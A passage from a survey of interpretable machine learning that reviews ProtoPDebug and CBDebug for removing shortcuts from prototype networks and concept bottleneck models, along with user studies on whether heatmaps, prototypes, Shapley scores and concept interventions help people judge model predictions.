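Prototype networks let a user review a fixed set of stored patches instead of the explanations of many separate predictions. ProtoPDebug, which Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, uses the user's feedback to retrain a ProtoPNet. It shows the user the training images that best match each prototype. If the matching patch is a shortcut, such as a patch of sky or a hospital's label, the user rejects it and the program adds it to a list of forbidden patches. The user can also approve good patches.

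Retraining then adds two terms to ProtoPNet's usual loss. The forgetting term is

(1/v) Σ max act(p, f)

where v is the number of classes and the sum runs over them. For each class, act(p, f) is the similarity between one of its prototypes p and one of its forbidden patches f, and the maximum picks the closest match. Suppose two prototypes are at squared distances of 0.1 and 10 from a forbidden patch. By ProtoPNet's formula, their similarities are 2.40 and 0.10, so the class contributes 2.40, and training pushes the nearer prototype away. A remembering term does the reverse for approved patches. The user then reviews the new prototypes, and the process repeats until there is nothing to reject.

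Repeated review is necessary because a network can replace one shortcut with another. In one test on bird photographs, a network stopped using tree branches after the user rejected them, but then learned to use a chain that appeared in photographs of the same species. After two rounds of corrections, the user accepted every prototype, and the average F1 for the five species rose from 0.56 to 0.62.

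Judging prototypes also saves work, because each judgement applies to every image. Older repair methods penalise a network for using pixels that a person has marked as irrelevant, so they need a separate mask for each image. Bontempelli and colleagues put coloured squares on the training photographs of three bird species and gave ProtoPDebug one example of each square. The resulting network did as well on photographs without squares as a network that had never seen the squares. A mask-based method for prototype networks did worse, even with masks for every training image.

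The results on chest x-rays are less reassuring. Debugging raised F1 from 0.26 to 0.54 for detecting COVID-19 in images from sources not used in training. This is a large improvement, but the classifier is still poor. If this F1 refers to the COVID-19 class, labelling every test patient positive would score 0.51.

ProtoPDebug also doesn't guarantee that a rejected shortcut is gone. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) presents Proto-RSet, which looks for a network that fits the data nearly as well but lacks the rejected prototypes. The paper compared the two methods using feedback from one person who had found all the known faulty prototypes. Afterwards, 21 of ProtoPDebug's prototypes (6.3%) still focused on the planted colour patches, compared with 7 of Proto-RSet's (0.5%). The user could remove those 7 by rejecting them too, whereas another round of ProtoPDebug might not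 remove the 21.

### Removing a concept and retraining

Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, extended this approach to models whose concepts are words. They tested it on PIP-Net, the prototype network whose patches serve as its concepts, and on post-hoc concept bottlenecks, which add named concepts to a trained network. A user marks the concepts that have no proper connection with the task, and the program removes them. Their method, CBDebug, then retrains the model in a way that makes it less likely to learn the same shortcut again.

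Suppose a model separates waterbirds from landbirds, and the user has rejected concepts such as "beach" and "forest". CBDebug uses the model's own scores for those concepts to estimate which photographs have which background, so nobody has to label the backgrounds by hand. It then makes a copy of the data with the bird labels shuffled and trains a small classifier to tell the real data from the shuffled data. If that classifier gives a photograph a probability η of coming from the shuffled data, the photograph's weight is

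u = η / (1 − η)

For example, a dataset might have 50 waterbirds and 50 landbirds, with 45 of each on their usual background. Shuffling the labels would give about 25 photographs of each combination of bird and background. A waterbird on water therefore gets a weight of 25/45, or about 0.56, and a waterbird on land gets 25/5, or 5. With these weights, every combination counts as 25 photographs, and the background no longer predicts the bird.

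A few photographs with very large weights can make training unstable, so CBDebug also alters some photographs that show the common combinations. It pastes in patches of an unwanted prototype, or blends in a picture of an unwanted concept, and leaves the label unchanged. For example, it might paste a piece of bamboo forest into a photograph of a waterbird on water. Finally, it retrains the model on the weighted and altered photographs.

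### Results on birds, cats and dogs

Enouen and Galhotra tested CBDebug on two datasets with known shortcuts. In Waterbirds, most training pictures show waterbirds over water and landbirds over land. In MetaShift, the indoor or outdoor setting helps predict whether the animal is a cat or a dog. The table gives worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst, such as waterbirds on land, because high average accuracy can hide a failure there.

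| Method | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, MetaShift | Concept bottleneck, Waterbirds | Concept bottleneck, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.9% | 52.4% | 25.8% | 84.5% |
| Removal only | 74.4% | 55.0% | 13.9% | 73.9% |
| Removal and ordinary retraining | 72.5% | 53.3% | 33.2% | 84.4% |
| ProtoPDebug | 71.6% | 52.4% | – | – |
| Reweighting without altered images | 74.2% | 56.1% | 55.6% | 87.3% |
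| CBDebug | 79.4% | 57.3% | 51.9% | 89.3% |

CBDebug improved all four models, by between 4.8 and 26.1 percentage points. The largest gain was for the concept bottleneck on Waterbirds, which rose from 25.8%, far worse than guessing between two classes, to 51.9%, about as good as guessing. Its results also varied greatly between sessions, with a standard deviation of 16.2 points, and reweighting alone did slightly better. The PIP-Net result on Waterbirds is more convincing because the repaired model is accurate enough to be useful in its worst group.

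Six computer science graduate students gave the feedback, each reviewing all four combinations of model and dataset. For PIP-Net, pairs of students who reviewed the same model agreed on 97.9% of their choices for Waterbirds and 82.4% for MetaShift. For the concept bottlenecks, they agreed on only 51.4% for Waterbirds and 44.8% for MetaShift. It seems easier to see that a patch shows the background than to decide whether a word such as "grooved" is relevant to cats.

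These students had an advantage over the uninformed participants in the 2022 study. Their instructions said that the models learned shortcuts, gave the example of a wolf classifier that relied on snow, and mentioned that some of the listed concepts were suspicious. The study therefore shows that people can pick out a bad concept when they are looking for one, but it doesn't show that they would notice one unprompted.

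The researchers also had GPT-3.5, an older language model, choose which concepts to remove. With its choices, CBDebug raised the bottleneck's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 58.3%. On celebrity portraits, where gender was a shortcut for predicting blond hair, worst-group accuracy rose from 8.7% to 51.3%, but average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%.

### Why removal alone can fail

Removing a concept can leave a model with too little information to classify correctly. Suppose a model predicts "waterbird" when 2 × water background + 0.5 × hooked beak is more than 1. Without the background, the score can't exceed 0.5, so the model never predicts "waterbird". It had learned to give beaks little weight because the background was easier to use. Enouen and Galhotra suspect that this is why removing concepts hurt the concept bottlenecks, which used only 10 to 30 concepts, but not PIP-Net,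 which used 100 to 200.

The remaining concepts can also carry the same information as the removed ones, either openly or through leakage. After "beach", "sea", "harbor" and "lake" were removed, "water" became the model's top concept for waterbirds under ordinary retraining. For landbirds, "bamboo" replaced "forest" and "tree". As long as the background still predicts the label in the training data, training will favor any concept that indicates the background. CBDebug breaks that connection in the data, much as balancing the two hospitals did in the pneumonia study. After retraining with CBDebug, the top concepts for waterbirds were all parts of birds, such as "duck-like body" and "hooked seabird beak".

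CBDebug treats a rejected concept as irrelevant to every class, which isn't always right. Snow may be a poor reason to call an animal a wolf but a good reason to label a scene as winter. ProtoPDebug can forbid a patch for one class and allow it for another.

### What a developer needs to begin with

The methods need different things before a developer can notice that a classifier relies on, say, a hospital's tag.

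| Approach | What the developer needs |
|---|---|
| Gradient heatmaps | Images with the tag, explained for the class that it predicts |
| TCAV | A suspicion about tags, and example images of them |
| Influence functions | A test image with the tag, and the attention to notice tags in the top training images |
| Grouped audio explanations | Clips that contain the shortcut, and someone to judge the resulting concepts |
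| OSCAR and its successor | A suspected attribute, labels for it, and balanced data |
| Prototype networks | A prototype that represents the tag, and a reviewer who recognises it |
| Concept bottlenecks | A concept list on which the tag appears |

Prototype networks have a practical advantage when a shortcut is visible and localised, like this tag. The reviewer can find it without suspecting a tag or happening to pick a tagged image. Rejecting the prototype also leads directly to a repair, because the model already scores every training image against that prototype.

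The advantage is smaller for concept bottlenecks, because a reviewer can reject a shortcut only if someone has put it on the concept list. The list for Waterbirds included "bamboo", "harbor" and dozens of other surroundings, but only because the researchers used a general list of objects and scenes. With a list of the medical signs of pneumonia, a reviewer would have no shortcut concept to reject, even if the model used the tag through leakage.

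None of these studies tested the same people on the same hidden shortcut in both kinds of model, so the size of the advantage is unknown. The advantage probably disappears for signals spread over a whole image, like the traces of JPEG compression in the bird photographs. Similarly, Achara and colleagues found that suppressing the shortcut regions did not reliably narrow the gap between subgroups for tissue slides from different hospitals or skin photographs from different collections, probably because differences in staining, colour and resolution affect every part of the image.

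## What people can do with each kind of explanation

People can like an explanation that doesn't improve their decisions. User studies therefore need to measure participants' decisions, such as whether they notice a wrong prediction, separately from their opinions of the explanation.

### Heatmaps and prototypes on the same tasks

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested post-hoc and built-in explanations on the same tasks, in 19 small studies with 950 online participants. Of the four methods tested, Grad-CAM (post-hoc) and BagNet (built-in) produce heatmaps, while ProtoPNet and ProtoTree are prototype networks. ProtoTree arranges its prototypes in a decision tree. In the main studies, participants judged bird photographs without seeing species names, so knowing about birds couldn't help them much.

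In the first task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the second, they saw explanations for four possible species and picked the one they thought was right, so random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

| Method | Kind | Accepted correct predictions | Accepted wrong predictions | Picked the right species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
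| Grad-CAM | Post-hoc | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | Built-in | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | Built-in | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | Built-in | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

With every method, participants accepted more than half of the wrong predictions. Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias. However, their study had no group without explanations, so it can't show how much of the misplaced trust the explanations caused. Some people may accept whatever a computer predicts, even without an explanation.

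ProtoPNet's users accepted the fewest wrong predictions, but Grad-CAM's users were best at picking the species. The last column covers only photographs that the network classified correctly. When the network was wrong, which is when users most need help, Grad-CAM's users picked the right species 26.4% of the time, hardly better than guessing. The researchers didn't run the task with misclassified photographs for the prototype networks.

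Participants also rated how similar each prototype looked to the matching part of the photograph. Their ratings had a correlation of only 0.06 with ProtoTree's own similarity scores. The correlations for ProtoPNet were higher, at 0.25 and 0.52, but neither was statistically significant. The p-values are what a test on ten data points would give, so the ProtoPNet result seems inconclusive.

Participants valued the explanations even though these hadn't reliably helped them find mistakes. They rated their understanding of the method between "fair" and "good", and lowered the rating slightly after learning how they had done. On average, they would give up explanations only for a model that was 6.2% more accurate in a low-risk setting, or 10.9% more accurate in a high-risk one.

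### Following the sum without seeing the resemblance

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, criticised HIVE for using ProtoPNet's misleading rectangles and for hiding the similarity scores from participants. They outlined the matching regions instead and tested six prototype networks on birds, cars and animals. Online workers judged a prototype and its match similar 40% of the time for ProtoPNet and 43% for the best network, so the rectangles are not the only reason the matches look odd to people.

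When Davoodi and colleagues asked people to predict ProtoPNet's output from its ten most active prototypes, participants were right 96% of the time. However, each prototype came with a class number and a confidence score, so a participant could choose the number that appeared most often near the top of the list without looking at the pictures. The researchers had also kept only photographs for which those ten prototypes were enough to reproduce the network's decision. The result shows that people can follow how the network adds up the prototypes' scores, which is useful, but it doesn't show that they know what the prototypes respond to.

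With ProtoPool, people were right only 49% of the time. Sharing prototypes between classes seems to shorten the list of prototypes but make the decision harder to follow.

### Shapley scores in fraud review

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* tested eight versions of Shapley scores on 37 people, including five professional fraud analysts and 25 people who had used Shapley explanations before. They reviewed 3,735 cases from five datasets, including real card payments, credit applications and maternal health records. For each case they saw the model's risk score and, except in the control condition, a bar chart of the four largest Shapley scores with short written reasons. They then decided whether the case was a risk.

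None of the eight versions reliably improved accuracy, but the estimates are imprecise. With the version that did best, the odds of a correct decision could plausibly have been anywhere from about 20% lower to 70% higher than without an explanation. The professionals worked about 12% faster than the others on a typical case but were no more accurate.

Conditional scores, which fill in missing features from people who share the known values, raised the odds of participants reporting higher confidence by 58%. Two other versions had almost as large an effect. Higher confidence without higher accuracy is a warning sign of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer too readily, but it doesn't prove that participants followed more of the model's mistakes. Marginal scores, which are better for finding shortcuts, had no significant effect on confidence or accuracy.

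In the audit, explanations that scored better on standard metrics of faithfulness or stability were no more likely to seem clear to participants or to increase their confidence. Participants were less confident when an explanation gave most of the weight to a few features. The version with the most concentrated weights did best on a common faithfulness test, but participants found it confusing.

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish between an explanation's faithfulness and its plausibility. A developer still needs faithfulness tests, but these tests don't measure which explanation an analyst will understand.

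### When experts correct concepts

Much of the evidence that correcting concepts improves a concept bottleneck's predictions comes from simulations in which every correction is right. *A two-step concept-based approach for enhanced interpretability and trust* simulates a clinician by replacing every predicted concept for a skin lesion with its true value, and reports better diagnoses on all its datasets. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses dataset labels to correct the concepts predicted for bird photographs, which raises accuracy from 76.5% to 83.2%. Even these corrections made about 440 right predictions wrong, while fixing about 830 wrong ones.

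In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) tested corrections by real experts. Twelve doctors with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin images with help from a concept bottleneck. The model displayed 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", each with a slider the doctor could move. It was right on seven of the ten images.

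Seven of the doctors used the sliders, making 93 changes, only 14 of which changed the model's diagnosis. The changes mostly made the concept values more accurate, but the model's diagnoses mostly did not improve. On the images where doctors made changes, their own diagnosis matched the model's 65.6% of the time both before and after the changes.

Furby and colleagues conclude that the model weighted the concepts differently than the doctors would have. Another possible reason is that the doctors typically changed only two or three concepts. Verghese and colleagues point out that correcting one concept without the others that usually accompany it can create a combination unlike any in the training data.

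The doctors who made corrections were right on 78.6% of images, compared with 78.0% for those who made none. Nobody diagnosed the images without the model, so the study can't show whether the model helped them. They rated the explanations 0.68 out of 1, which is average for the questionnaire used.

A second experiment, in which 104 people played blackjack, had a better comparison. The model suggested moves, and its concepts included the player's total and the dealer's first card. Just seeing the concepts helped people choose the best move. With an accurate model, players who saw them did so 91.0% of the time, compared with 84.6% for players who saw only the suggestion. With a less accurate model, the figures were 81.4% and 78.1%.

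Letting players correct the concepts did not reliably improve their performance further. With the less accurate model, players who made corrections did better than those who had the option but didn't use it (84.3% against 75.7%). With the accurate model, they did slightly worse. Players chose whether to make corrections, so the two groups may have differed in skill or effort.

Results from prostate scans are more encouraging. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes three studies with radiologists. In one, ten radiologists rated feature attributions poorly on trust, understanding and usefulness. In a companion study, also with ten radiologists, attributions did not improve lesion detection. In the third, radiologists used interactive concept explanations, with positive results for understanding, trust and the accuracy of their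 cancer-risk scores. The review cites this as evidence that the type of explanation matters. That may be right, but the studies also differed in design, and the third had only seven participants.

### Corrections from people who aren't sure

Researchers who simulate corrections also assume that the person making them is certain. Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, asked 89 online participants to label the concepts in bird photographs and give a probability for each option, such as a 70% chance that the beak is dagger-shaped. Part of the bird was hidden in many photographs, so participants could not be certain about every concept.

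Participants tended to underestimate the probability of unlikely options and overestimate that of likely ones. When the researchers used these answers as corrections, some turned wrong predictions into right ones, and others turned right ones into wrong ones. Training the models on uncertain labels reduced the problem but did not remove it, and too much uncertainty in training made the models worse.

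The cat and dog classifier described earlier shows how an uncertain correction can fail. Its value for "fur" was 0.99 for cats and 0.90 for dogs, and the label predictor used that difference to tell them apart. A user who is 90% sure that a cat in a dark photograph has fur might reasonably enter 0.90. The model would then predict "dog", because it had learned to use the number as a code for the class rather than as a degree of belief that the animal has fur.

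An older dataset records only whether its annotators were "guessing", "probably" right or "definitely" right. Collins and colleagues found that the benefit of a correction could depend heavily on which probability they substituted for "probably". A hospital that adds a "not sure" button to a concept model would also have to choose a probability for that answer and test the choice with its own staff. Specialists may make fewer errors than the participants in this study, who were not bird experts, but they also can't see a leg that is hidden.

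### What doctors and teachers want to do

In *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) asked nine doctors and five computer science teachers what they would do with an explanation. During the interviews, participants worked through a scenario with a mock-up of an AI system, in which the doctors had to choose a drug dose and the teachers had to place students in courses. From the interviews, the researchers compiled 12 kinds of information and 60 actions.

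The table lists six of the 12. Mansi and colleagues did not test any of the five methods, so the last column matches each method to the information it provides.

| Information wanted | Actions linked to it | Methods that provide it |
|---|---|---|
| How the input variables relate to the output | Compare the output with one's own knowledge, recognise options, consult a colleague | SHAP, Anchors, prototype networks, concept bottlenecks |
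| How other inputs would change the output | Anticipate outcomes, change a decision, ask for support | DiCE, concept interventions |
| Where the data came from | Decide whether to use the system, set expectations | Prototype networks, for a few training images |
| Links to trusted sources, such as medical guidelines | Check the output, ask for more information | None |
| What other users decided, and why | Understand their choices, compare cases | None |
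| How to give feedback or get help | Report an error, contact someone | None |

Participants most often mentioned a need for links to trusted sources. A hospital could add these links to any of the five methods, but a better attribution method would not provide them.

Most of the actions were mental, such as understanding the model, deciding how far to trust it or thinking of an alternative treatment. The researchers counted 2,190 of these, compared with 270 actions in the outside world and 200 interactions with the system. One doctor said seeing the model's variables would make them trust it more. This counts as an action in the catalogue, but the Shapley audit suggests why greater trust shouldn't count as a success by itself. The interviews record what people expected to do with a mock-up, which may differ from what they would do on a busy ward.

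### Developers, expert users and affected people

Orgad and colleagues judge how actionable a finding is by how precisely it specifies an action and how well that action has been tested. For changes to a model, they ask whether the result beats ordinary alternatives and leaves the model's other behaviour intact. For decisions made with a model, they ask whether the explanation improves people's performance, whether people understand it, and whether rerunning the method gives the same explanation.

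The most precise action a developer can take is to reject a prototype or concept, because the program can then retrain the model without it. CBDebug's gains in worst-group accuracy are good evidence that this can work, although its lower average accuracy on the celebrity portraits shows that it can also harm other behaviour. SHAP, Anchors and DiCE can give the developer something to test, such as a suspicious feature, but they don't repair the model. The ordinary alternative to using explanations is to change each feature across the whole test set and count how many predictions change. None of these studies measured whether an explanation finds a fault faster than that. The study of 200 people judging dog-breed classifiers suggests that users may miss a shortcut when nobody has warned them about it.

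An expert user wants to know when to overrule the model. The Shapley audit found no improvement in these decisions, and the evidence for concept-based explanations is mixed. In the original Anchors study, rules helped students recognise when they couldn't predict the model, but predicting a model is different from knowing whether it is right. The built-in methods are more stable, because a trained prototype network or concept bottleneck normally gives the same explanation for the same input. Anchors and DiCE can give different explanations on a second run, and a doctor who noticed this might reasonably stop using them.

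DiCE is the only one of the five methods designed to suggest a change that would lead to a different decision for the affected person. Validating its advice by Orgad and colleagues' standard would require following refused loan applicants to see whether they made the suggested change and then got the loan. None of these studies did so, and Mansi and colleagues interviewed doctors and teachers but no patients or students. A concept bottleneck could help someone contest a decision instead. A patient who learns that the model counted a bone spur can ask a radiologist to check whether there is one, which is easier than disputing a SHAP score or a resemblance between two image patches.

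None of these studies gave the same people all five kinds of explanation for the same task. HIVE comes closest to comparing post-hoc and built-in explanations, but its post-hoc method was Grad-CAM, and it included no concept bottlenecks. Differences between the results for SHAP, Anchors and concepts could therefore come from the tasks or the participants as easily as from the explanations.
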